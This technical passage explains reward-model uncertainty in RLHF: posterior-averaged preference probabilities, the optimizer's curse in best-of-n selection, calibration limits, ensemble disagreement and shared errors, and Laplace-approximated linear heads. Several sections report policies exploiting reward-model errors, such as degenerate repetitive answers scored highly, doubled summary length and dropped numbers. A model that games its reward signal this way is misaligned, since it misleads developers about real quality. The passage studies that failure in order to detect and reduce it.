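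Suppose the margin is equally likely to be 5 or $-1$, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 3. The corresponding preference probabilities are 0.99 and 0.27, which average 0.63, whereas the probability at the mean margin is 0.88. The averages differ because the logistic curve is nearly flat above 2. Raising the margin from 2 to 5 adds only 0.11 to the probability, while lowering it from 2 to $-1$ subtracts 0.61.

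For a normal posterior with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the physicist David MacKay published a convenient approximation in 1992:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

With a mean of 2, the probability is 0.84 for a standard deviation of 1, about 0.72 for 3 and 0.58 for 10. *RewardUQ* describes the same effect for models that treat the reward itself as noisy, and the algebra is the same whether the spread comes from noise or from ignorance. Gaussian noise smooths the logistic function, which approaches a constant 0.5 as the noise grows.

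Averaging over a symmetric posterior changes the predicted probability but not the predicted winner, so an accuracy test cannot detect the error from using a single score. But if a model predicts 0.88 for a group of pairs and the favoured response wins 72 percent of the time, the average cross-entropy loss is about 0.69, practically the same as predicting 0.5 for every pair. A developer who automatically accepts any label with a predicted probability above 0.85 would accept the labels for all these pairs, and 28 percent of them would be wrong.

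*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a tutorial, recommends rescaling the scores with an additional calibration layer wherever an application needs reliable probabilities. Such a layer can correct overconfidence on average, but if its only input is the margin, it must treat two pairs with the same margin alike, even when one margin is more uncertain. MacKay's formula accounts for this difference by dividing the margin by 1.18 when its standard deviation is 1 and by 2.13 when it is 3.

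### What the size of a margin means

The margin between two scores does not show whether the scores are right. If they are right, a small margin indicates that annotators will disagree. But a reward model could give a margin of zero both to pair A in the earlier example, a well-established tie, and to pair B, which nobody had judged. *RewardUQ* lists several methods that treat a smaller margin as greater uncertainty about the preference, and notes that they do not model uncertainty about the reward.

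Large margins are also ambiguous, because a model can produce them by extrapolation. Suppose the training comparisons involve responses that differ by about 1 unit in formality, and the resulting posterior for the weight on formality has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Optimization then finds a response that is 10 units more formal than its rival. The margin is 5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the formal response a 99.3 percent chance of winning. But the standard deviation of the margin has also grown tenfold, to 3, and averaging over the posterior lowers the chance to about 91 percent.

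Making the response more formal would push the probability computed from the single score towards 100 percent. The averaged probability cannot exceed 95 percent, because there is a 5 percent chance that the weight is negative and people dislike formality. Even that limit is generous, since it assumes the reward stays linear at ten times the distance the data cover, and people may like a little formality but hate a lot of it.

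Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a reward model with only 70 million parameters on preferences generated by a larger reward model, which served as the standard of quality. After long reinforcement learning against the small model, the policy was asked about companies that give back to the community, and its answer repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The small model scored this answer 7.1, and the larger one scored it $-0.9$. The two scales need not match, but the larger model's scores had collapsed over the course of training while the small model's kept rising.

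More recent measurements show the same problem in larger models and without policy optimization. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports results for reward models trained on comparisons of mathematical solutions. The standard design was 97 percent accurate on held-out comparisons of the same kind. On general chat and code it was 50.5 percent accurate, no better than guessing, yet its average margin only fell from 1.60 to 0.76.

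Another design, which derives the reward from a language model's output probabilities, was just as accurate on the familiar comparisons. On mathematical solutions worded differently from those in training, its accuracy dropped to 51.5 percent, while its average margin fell only from 1.38 to 1.04. The paper divides each margin by the standard deviation of the scores on that test set, so these figures don't translate into preference probabilities. But they show that a reward model can still score responses far apart, relative to the spread of its scores, when its rankings are little better than chance.

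### How selection favours overestimates

When a system selects the response with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if the reward model's errors average out to zero. If a reward model scores 16 equally good responses, each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score will be too high by 1.77 on average. With 4 responses the figure is 1.03, and with 64 it is 2.34.

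Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The option with the highest estimate is usually good, overestimated by chance, or both. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of the effect for systems that generate several candidate changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. The same formula applies to best-of-$n$ sampling. Let the true quality of the responses have variance $\tau^2$ and the scoring errors variance $e^2$, with both normally distributed and independent. On average the top score is too high by

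$$(1-h^2)\,\sqrt{\tau^2+e^2}\;\kappa_n, \qquad h^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2},$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws and $h^2$ is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. The table gives the results for sixteen responses whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of scoring error | Top score, relative to average | True quality of that response, relative to average |
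|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 |

When the reward model is less reliable, the improvement measured by its scores is therefore larger, but the actual improvement is smaller. Selection is still worthwhile in every row, because the chosen response is better than average.

A fixed threshold has a similar effect even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a harmful change whose true effect is below zero by one standard deviation of the measurement error. If the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements are too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Similarly, if a filter kept every response above some score, the mediocre responses it kept would have scores that were too high on average.

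Reward-model errors are rarely independent, since all the scores come from the same network. If the errors on any two of the sixteen equally good responses have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess falls from 1.77 to 0.88, because the shared part of the error shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect which response is chosen. This kind of excess accounts for part of the apparent gain that vanished when Eisenstein and colleagues had other reward models judge the selected summaries.

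The problem is worse when some scores are more uncertain than others. Suppose eight of the sixteen equally good responses resemble the training data and have scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other eight are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. An unfamiliar response then gets the highest score about 97 percent of the time. Picking the highest score therefore favors the responses about which the data provide the least information, and the score does not show this.

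In the simple normal model with equal error variances, true quality keeps improving as $n$ grows, only more slowly than the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-$n$ experiments in which performance first rises and then falls. The simple model doesn't produce a fall, but large errors concentrated among bad responses could. If a few degenerate responses sometimes receive very high scores, a large sample will probably contain at least one of them, while a small sample usually won't.

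### Why not just use the posterior mean?

A decision theorist could object that someone who must choose now, can't collect more data and cares only about expected reward doesn't need to know the uncertainty of each score. The expected reward of a response, given the data $D$, is its posterior mean $\bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\mid D]$. For this person, a response with a posterior mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 3 is a better choice than one with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

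The objection extends to reinforcement learning. Expected reward is linear in the reward function and the KL penalty doesn't depend on it, so for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\mid D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\bar r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Optimizing against the posterior mean is the same as optimizing the average over all plausible reward functions. It also removes the optimizer's curse. If the chosen response has a posterior mean of 2, its expected true reward is 2, no matter how many other responses it beat, because the posterior already accounts for all the data the choice depends on. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian estimates as the remedy.

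This argument is correct under its assumptions. Whether a developer should be risk-neutral is open to question, since Bradley-Terry scores measure log-odds of preference, and harm need not be proportional to them. For example, the harm from a response that scores 5 below average might outweigh the benefit of one that scores 5 above. But even a risk-neutral developer has a problem, because ordinary training doesn't produce the posterior mean.

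For the three unanimous votes, a uniform prior on the preference probability gives the margin a posterior mean of 1.83 and a mode of 1.39, while the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Standard training estimates the margin by maximum likelihood or, with weight decay, by something like the posterior mode. Yang and colleagues treat the score of an ordinary trained reward model as the output at the most probable parameters.

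In practice the score is further from the mean than this suggests, because it also depends on randomness in training. The ten output layers that Banerjee and colleagues trained on identical data disagreed, as did the many reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues that differed only in their seeds. Training therefore doesn't produce the posterior mean, since there is only one for a given dataset and prior. A trained reward model is closer to a single draw from the set of functions that fit the data. Suppose sixteen responses have equal posterior means, and their trained scores are independent draws from posteriors with a standard deviation of 1. The optimizer's curse then applies in full, and the top score will on average be 1.77 above its posterior mean.

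Averaging the scores of several reward models comes closer to the posterior mean than using a single model's score, but the average keeps any error that all the models share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested averaging with reward models of 44 million parameters, very small by current standards. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, using the average score avoided overoptimization when the training labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. Methods that also lowered the score of responses on which the models disagreed avoided it even with noisy labels. A risk-neutral chooser who knew the true posterior mean would not have needed that penalty, so the average of a few models was evidently a poor estimate of that mean.

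Turning a noisy score into a posterior mean requires an estimate of the noise. Suppose the prior for quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are also normal. The posterior mean is then the score multiplied by its reliability, $h^2$. If response 1 scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and response 2 scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, their reliabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so their posterior means are 0.6 and 1.6. A risk-neutral chooser needs only these means and picks response 2, even though response 1 has the higher raw score.

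Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice of this kind with three options. The worst option had the least certain reward, so it could easily receive the highest estimate by luck. Policies based on the estimates alone had a 39 percent chance of doing worse than an even spread over the three options. When the policy also took the variances into account, the chance was 0.15 percent. They designed the example to make uncertainty matter, and it measures the risk of doing worse than the even spread, not the expected reward. But a policy wouldn't need to be risk-averse to discount the worst option, because shrinking each estimate according to its reliability would also discount it.

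If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-$n$ sampling returns the same response with or without it. In reinforcement learning, however, the optimized policy depends on $r/\beta$, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$. A stronger KL penalty can therefore replace shrinkage when reliability is uniform, but not when some responses have much less support in the data than others.

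### Why good average calibration is not enough

A reward model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Bad miscalibration on ordinary test data would make overconfidence easy to detect, but recent measurements suggest that training can make the average error fairly small. *RewardUQ* tested reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and found an average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency of less than 0.1 for every method, at both 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The gaps were small partly because the researchers had discarded training settings whose gap exceeded 0.05 on validation data. They also saw diminishing returns from larger models in a ranking that penalizes confident mistakes, and attributed this to greater overconfidence. But they found the smaller models slightly overconfident too, on the few pairs where their predictions were far from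 0.5.

Other results vary widely with the model and scoring method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7 percent on the RewardBench test set for its baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B. A version trained to output a probability distribution over quality ratings had an error of 5.2 percent and an accuracy of 91 percent, compared with 70 percent for the baseline. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of 2.8 percent for a reward model that learns from real user conversations. The researchers used half of a benchmark to fit a two-parameter conversion from margins to probabilities, then measured the error on the other half. The result shows that margins can give good probabilities on data similar to that used for the fit, but a new kind of prompt might need a different conversion.

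Even a calibration error of zero would leave individual scores in doubt. One label isn't enough to check whether a prediction of 0.7 was right for a given pair, so a calibration test must pool many pairs with similar predictions, and errors within the pool can cancel. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast that gives a 30 percent chance of rain in two situations. If it rains 20 percent of the time in one and 40 percent in the other, the forecast passes the pooled test but is wrong in both. Similarly, a reward model might predict 0.7 for many cooking pairs and equally many legal ones. If the favoured response wins 90 percent of the cooking pairs and 50 percent of the legal ones, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, even though its legal predictions are no better than chance.

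A reward model can also be well calibrated without distinguishing better answers from worse ones. If it gives every pair a probability of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated on a test that includes each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* recommends. Thies and colleagues did find that, on RewardBench 2, better-calibrated Bradley-Terry reward models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness on such prompts because a small mistake can ruin an answer.

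Optimization then changes the mix of responses that the average depends on. Suppose a reward model predicts a 0.95 probability that the favored response wins in each of a large group of held-out pairs. That probability is correct for 99 percent of the pairs, but in the other 1 percent the favored response has an unfamiliar style and wins only half the time. The observed win rate for the whole group is 0.9455, so the calibration error is 0.0045, which few tests could distinguish from zero. If the high scores lead the policy to adopt the unfamiliar style in every response, the error on the policy's own output is 0.45.

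## Estimating uncertainty from disagreement between reward models

A developer can train several reward models for the same task and compare their scores to see how much a score depends on chance differences in training. Such a set of models is called an ensemble, and *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

### From five scores to a mean and a spread

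The developer trains $K$ reward models, the members of the ensemble, and scores each response with all of them. The ensemble's estimate of the reward is the mean of the scores, and its estimate of the uncertainty is their sample standard deviation:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad s(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

Ensembles commonly have five members. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

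Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| Response B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

A and B have equal means, but a developer who had trained only member 1 would have chosen B by a wide margin, and one who had trained only member 4 would have chosen A by an even wider one.

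The five members' margins imply that an annotator prefers B with probability 0.89, 0.88, 0.82, 0.04 and 0.08, which average 0.54. The entropy of that average is 0.69 nats, of which 0.36 comes from disagreement between the members. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that whether this 0.36 counts as epistemic depends on what the developer deploys. It does if the developer will pick one of the five models, because the disagreement is then uncertainty about which to pick. If the developer deploys the averaged prediction instead, there is no model left to choose, and the same 0.36 becomes part of that prediction's own entropy. A developer who stores only the 0.54 can't distinguish this pair from one that the members agree is a near-tie.

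Five scores also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores were normally distributed, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample value. Chance could easily explain a difference between 0.8 and 1.2, but the difference between 0.07 and 2.5 is far too large for that.

### A common zero point

Comparisons determine a reward model's scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, and this constant can differ between ensemble members. Suppose the five members add 3, −2, 0, 1 and −2 to all their scores for the prompt above. No margin changes, but A's scores are now 4.9, 0.0, 2.0, 3.1 and 0.0, and their standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 2.1. The ranking by mean score stays the same because every response's mean shifts by the same amount. The standard deviation becomes misleading, and Eisenstein and colleagues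 note that the median and the minimum become meaningless as well.

With the centring penalty that they add, each member's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centred}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})+r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)^2,$$

with $\eta = 0.01$ in their experiments. If a pair has a margin of 2, the penalty is zero only for scores of 1 and −1, so each member learns to put its zero point midway between the two responses. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that practitioners often overlook this step.

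The penalty acts only on training prompts, so members may still add different constants to their scores on a new prompt. A developer can cancel these constants exactly by subtracting each member's score for a reference response from its other scores before computing the spread. With A as the reference, B's scores become 2.1, 2.0, 1.5, −3.1 and −2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.6, regardless of the constants. This measures uncertainty about B relative to A, which is what matters when a policy chooses between them.

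Reward models from different developers may also use different scales. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract each model's mean score and divide by a scale factor, using a separate calibration set. They show that applying the same adjustment to every prompt does not remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt, which still inflate the disagreement.

### What makes the members differ, and what it costs

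If the members had the same starting weights, data and data order, they would be copies of one another. Something in their training has to vary, and the choice largely determines the cost:

| What varies between members | Training cost | Cost of scoring one response |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | $K$ pretraining runs and $K$ fine-tuning runs | $K$ passes, through $K$ stored models |
| Fine-tuning seed | $K$ fine-tuning runs | $K$ passes, through $K$ stored models |
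| Resampled comparisons | $K$ fine-tuning runs, each on fewer distinct comparisons | $K$ passes, through $K$ stored models |
| Low-rank adapters | $K$ runs that each train a small share of the weights | $K$ passes, through one stored model with $K$ adapters |
| Small heads on a frozen model | $K$ very small networks | One pass, plus $K$ small heads |

Varying the pretraining seed requires by far the most compute, because pretraining usually takes much more than fine-tuning. It was feasible for Eisenstein and colleagues because their largest ensemble members had 3 billion parameters, and they released all 15 pretrained models. Starting from public language models by different developers also varies the pretraining and takes less compute, though these models may have learned from much of the same text.

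Varying only the fine-tuning seed lets all ensemble members start from the same pretrained model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the members differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data, both of which the seed determined.

Resampling gives each member its own dataset, usually by drawing $n$ comparisons with replacement from the original $n$. Each member then sees about 63 percent of the distinct comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* avoided this because training on less data raises validation loss and worsens performance. Gleave and Irving resampled, but suspected that their members were still too similar because all came from the same pretrained model.

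Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. This saves storage, but each adapter changes the computation inside the network, so scoring a response still takes one forward pass per ensemble member. *RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required.

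Small heads require the least compute and memory. The frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of features once, and each head turns those features into a score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten linear heads on Gemma-2B-IT, adding only 20,480 trainable parameters. The whole ensemble took up about 9.34 gigabytes and returned ten scores in a single pass. However, all the heads depend on the same features. If the frozen model represents a correct drug dose and a wrong one in the same way, each head will score the two responses identically, and the spread between heads will not reveal the error.

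*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of models that predict a robot's movements, found that ensembles of independently trained members were about half as overconfident as ensembles whose members shared a network. At the longest reported horizon, the independent ensemble's errors were still 5.2 times as large as its spread implied. Only 15 percent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68 percent expected from a calibrated normal distribution. Reward models may behave differently, but heads on a frozen language model also share a network, so the same mechanism applies.

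Weight averaging reduces the scoring cost further by merging the members into one network. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) explains that if the members come from similar training trajectories, the network with the average weights approximates the average of their outputs:

$$f\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\theta_k\Big) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f(\theta_k).$$

For linear heads, the two sides are exactly equal. The merged model needs only one forward pass and roughly preserves the ensemble's mean, but its output does not show how much the original members disagreed. It would score A and B at about 2.0 each, even though the members had disagreed about B.

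### What the spread approximates

Ideally, the spread would equal the standard deviation of the posterior. Whether it does depends on how the members differ, as the earlier two-feature reward illustrates. A large ensemble of such models, trained to convergence on the 100 comparisons that differed only in accuracy, would have these spreads:

| How the members differ | Spread of accuracy weight | Spread of formality weight |
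|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights with standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random initial weights with standard deviation 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resampled comparisons, same initial weights | 0.20 | 0 |
| Random initial weights with standard deviation 1, and a penalty for leaving them | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| The same, with resampled comparisons | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| *Posterior standard deviation* | *0.20* | *1.0* |

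When all members train on the same comparisons, they converge to the same accuracy weight, even though a different sample of 100 judgments would have given a different weight. Each member keeps its initial formality weight, so the spread in formality weights depends on the scale of the random initial weights, which programmers usually choose to make training stable. That spread matches the posterior only if the scale equals the standard deviation of the prior.

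Young proves a general version of this result for models that fit a fixed dataset exactly. The ensemble's variance for a new input $x_\star$ is $\alpha^2\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that lies outside the directions the data cover. The formula's median error in experiments was 1.9 percent. The formula does not include the true epistemic uncertainty, so the variance can be far too large or far too small.

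Young also analyses predictors that train across many datasets and learn to infer the answer from examples in their input. If training leads every member of an ensemble to the same ideal predictor, their disagreement falls to zero even when the answer remains completely uncertain. In the experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed constant.

The second-to-last ensemble row in the table resembles the small-head ensemble in *RewardUQ*, which adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{init}}\rVert^2$ to keep the heads near their different starting points. In the linear example, this penalty preserves the uncertainty about formality but understates the uncertainty about accuracy, because all members are trained on the same judgments. Resampling the judgments for each member adds the missing uncertainty.

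The ensemble with both ingredients matches the posterior only if the reward is linear in fixed features, the posterior is close to normal, and the initial weights and the penalty both match the prior. A fine-tuned language model meets none of these conditions exactly. In an ensemble of such models, most weights start at the same pretrained values in every member, as if the prior gave them no uncertainty. The spread of the members' scores is therefore better understood as a measure of how sensitive the score is to whatever the developer varied. A large spread shows that the comparisons and the training procedure together do not determine the score.

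This sensitivity can still be useful for comparing responses. When *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained a policy against the average of five 44-million-parameter reward models, the variance between members almost tripled during training with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. So disagreement increased as the policy moved away from the data. However, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which examined models that predict the consequences of actions, found that disagreement ranked prediction errors well only near familiar situations. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a trained policy chose the actions and 0.027 when the actions were random.

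### Pretraining seeds compared with fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the expensive form of diversity is worth having. In 2023 they built ensembles of five from their T5 reward models. In one kind, the members had different pretraining seeds, and in the other they had the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds. Each ensemble picked the highest mean score among 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. A larger T5 reward model then judged how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy:

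| Task and size of each member | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

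On summaries, using different pretraining seeds more than doubled the gain from an ensemble without increasing the compute needed for scoring. The gains are still modest compared with the effect of model size. Five 770-million-parameter members with different pretraining seeds did about as well on summaries as a single 3-billion-parameter model, which has fewer parameters than the five combined.

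The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest members with a different judge, PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds clearly beat the other kind on summaries, but the difference on assistant replies was not statistically significant.

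Results with reinforcement learning were less consistent. On summaries with the weakest KL penalty, policies trained against a single 770-million-parameter reward model averaged 1.43 from the T5 judge, compared with 1.56 for an ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 for five with different pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, policies trained against the two ensembles scored almost the same (2.36 and 2.37), well above the 1.73 for a single model. Across all settings, overoptimization was most common with single models and least common with ensembles that used different pretraining seeds.

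These results concern the mean score. Taking the minimum, or subtracting the standard deviation, made little difference in most of the best-of-$n$ tests.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can reveal an error only if some members don't make it. Eisenstein and colleagues found several drastic changes in policies during reinforcement learning that ensembles didn't prevent, even when their members were pretrained with different seeds. On one task, summaries of posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. The annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and every member had learned an exaggerated version of that preference. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, the policies learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. All the members rewarded such summaries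 because fewer claims meant fewer chances to be wrong.

The assistant's habit of answering in lists is a less clear case. The policy trained against the whole ensemble also came to write lists about half the time, although only three of the five reward models had this effect when used alone. The other two may have rewarded lists less, in which case the spread in scores could have indicated a problem that the mean did not show.

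Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move the policy into regions where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the two-feature example, suppose the training pairs show that people like a little more detail, but none includes an answer that is too long. Every member will learn a positive weight for detail and give an absurdly long answer a very high score.

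More recent reward models also share sources of error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and linked several of their stylistic biases to imbalances in those data. The models often relied on stylistic features more than human judgments justified. Pretraining is another shared source of error. Christian and colleagues found differences between Llama and Gemma reward models, so the members of an all-Llama ensemble could agree closely on a word such as "freedom", while those of a mixed ensemble would disagree.

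### Covariance between evaluators

Afrin and Shihab work out how much shared errors matter. In the simplest version of their model, the error of member $k$ on a response is $e_k = c + u_k$, where $c$ is an error that all members share and $u_k$ is that member's own error. If these parts are independent and average to zero over responses, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[\bar e] = \mathrm{Var}[c] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[u]}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \mathrm{Var}[u].$$

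Averaging the ensemble members reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. The spread $s$ measures only the individual errors, so it cannot be used to estimate the shared error.

If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}[\bar e] = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\rho\Big),$$

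and $K$ members are worth only $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For five members whose errors have a standard deviation of 1:

| Correlation between members' errors | Typical error of the mean | Typical spread | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1.04 |

As the correlation between the members' errors rises, the members agree more and their average becomes less accurate. Adding members does little to help. With a correlation of 0.75, even an unlimited number of members would leave a typical error of 0.87 and a spread of 0.50.

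Correlated errors also weaken an ensemble's protection against the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example of sixteen equally good responses, an ensemble of five members with uncorrelated errors reduces the average overestimate of the winner from 1.77 to 0.79. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate falls only to 1.58.

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can determine the shared error from the scores alone. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. Response A would get its five scores near 2.0 if its true quality were 2 and the members were right, but also if its true quality were −1 and every member overrated it by about 3. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human judgments or a program that checks the answer, or an assumption about how the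 errors arise.

To measure the overlap, Afrin and Shihab combined four public reward models: two versions of DeBERTa, one model built on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. Judged against a separate Llama-based reward model, the four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.55. That figure may be too pessimistic, because the Llama-based model also makes errors. They prove that independent noise in the reference cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the members, and they propose using two references with independent errors, whose noise cancels in the covariance calculation. However, if the reference shares errors with the members, those errors go undetected.

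In a second experiment, on grade-school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab replaced the reference model with an exact check of the answer. They compared all 31 combinations of five reward models, with each combination choosing among 32 answers from a language model with 360 million parameters. The full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8), and it clearly reduced the overestimation of the chosen answers. But it chose a correct answer for only 10 percent of the test problems, although about 37 percent had at least one correct candidate. The language model solved only 3 percent of problems per attempt, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

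Outside evidence can also be hard to collect in useful amounts. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed upper limit on the error that remains in an ensemble's average, and computed it from 80 pairs of answers to the mathematics problems. The allowance for the small sample was about 0.61, while the median estimate of the error variance was only 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be informative. They calculated that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs.

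## Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training or scoring, and the spread of its scores depends on what the developer chose to vary among its members. Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model. The most direct method computes a posterior over only the last layer's weights, where the calculation is easy.

### A Bayesian linear head

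A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding $z$, a list of a few hundred to several thousand numbers. A linear head then computes the score as $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top z$. This has the same form as the two-feature reward from earlier, but with hundreds or thousands of features.

As *RewardUQ* describes the method, the weights $\theta$ start with a normal prior that has mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

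$$J(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\theta^\top(z_i^+-z_i^-)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Its minimum, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, is the most probable set of weights, and ordinary training with weight decay finds it. The rest of the posterior has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation therefore replaces $J$ with a quadratic function that has the same minimum and the same curvature there:

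$$J(\theta)\approx J(\theta_{\text{MAP}})+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{MAP}}).$$

The approximate posterior is a normal distribution with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, because its negative log density is quadratic. The curvature matrix $H$ is the information matrix from the two-feature example, which weights comparison $i$ by $p_i(1-p_i)$, with $\lambda I$ as the prior term.

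The score of a new response is linear in $\theta$, so it is normal too, with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}^\top z$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$.

The method needs little extra memory or computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it after ordinary training to a head with about 512 parameters. The matrix for such a head has 262,144 entries and takes up about a megabyte. With 4,096 features, the matrix would take up 67 megabytes, and scoring a response would still take one pass through the language model.

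The same matrix for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter network would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a common shortcut, which keeps only the diagonal of $H$ so that memory grows linearly with the number of parameters. This treats the weights as independent of each other, which can make the uncertainty estimate badly wrong. In the earlier example where the more accurate response was also always more formal, $H$ has 26 on the diagonal and 25 off it. The full matrix gives a standard deviation of 1.41 for the difference between the two weights, but the diagonal alone gives 0.28.

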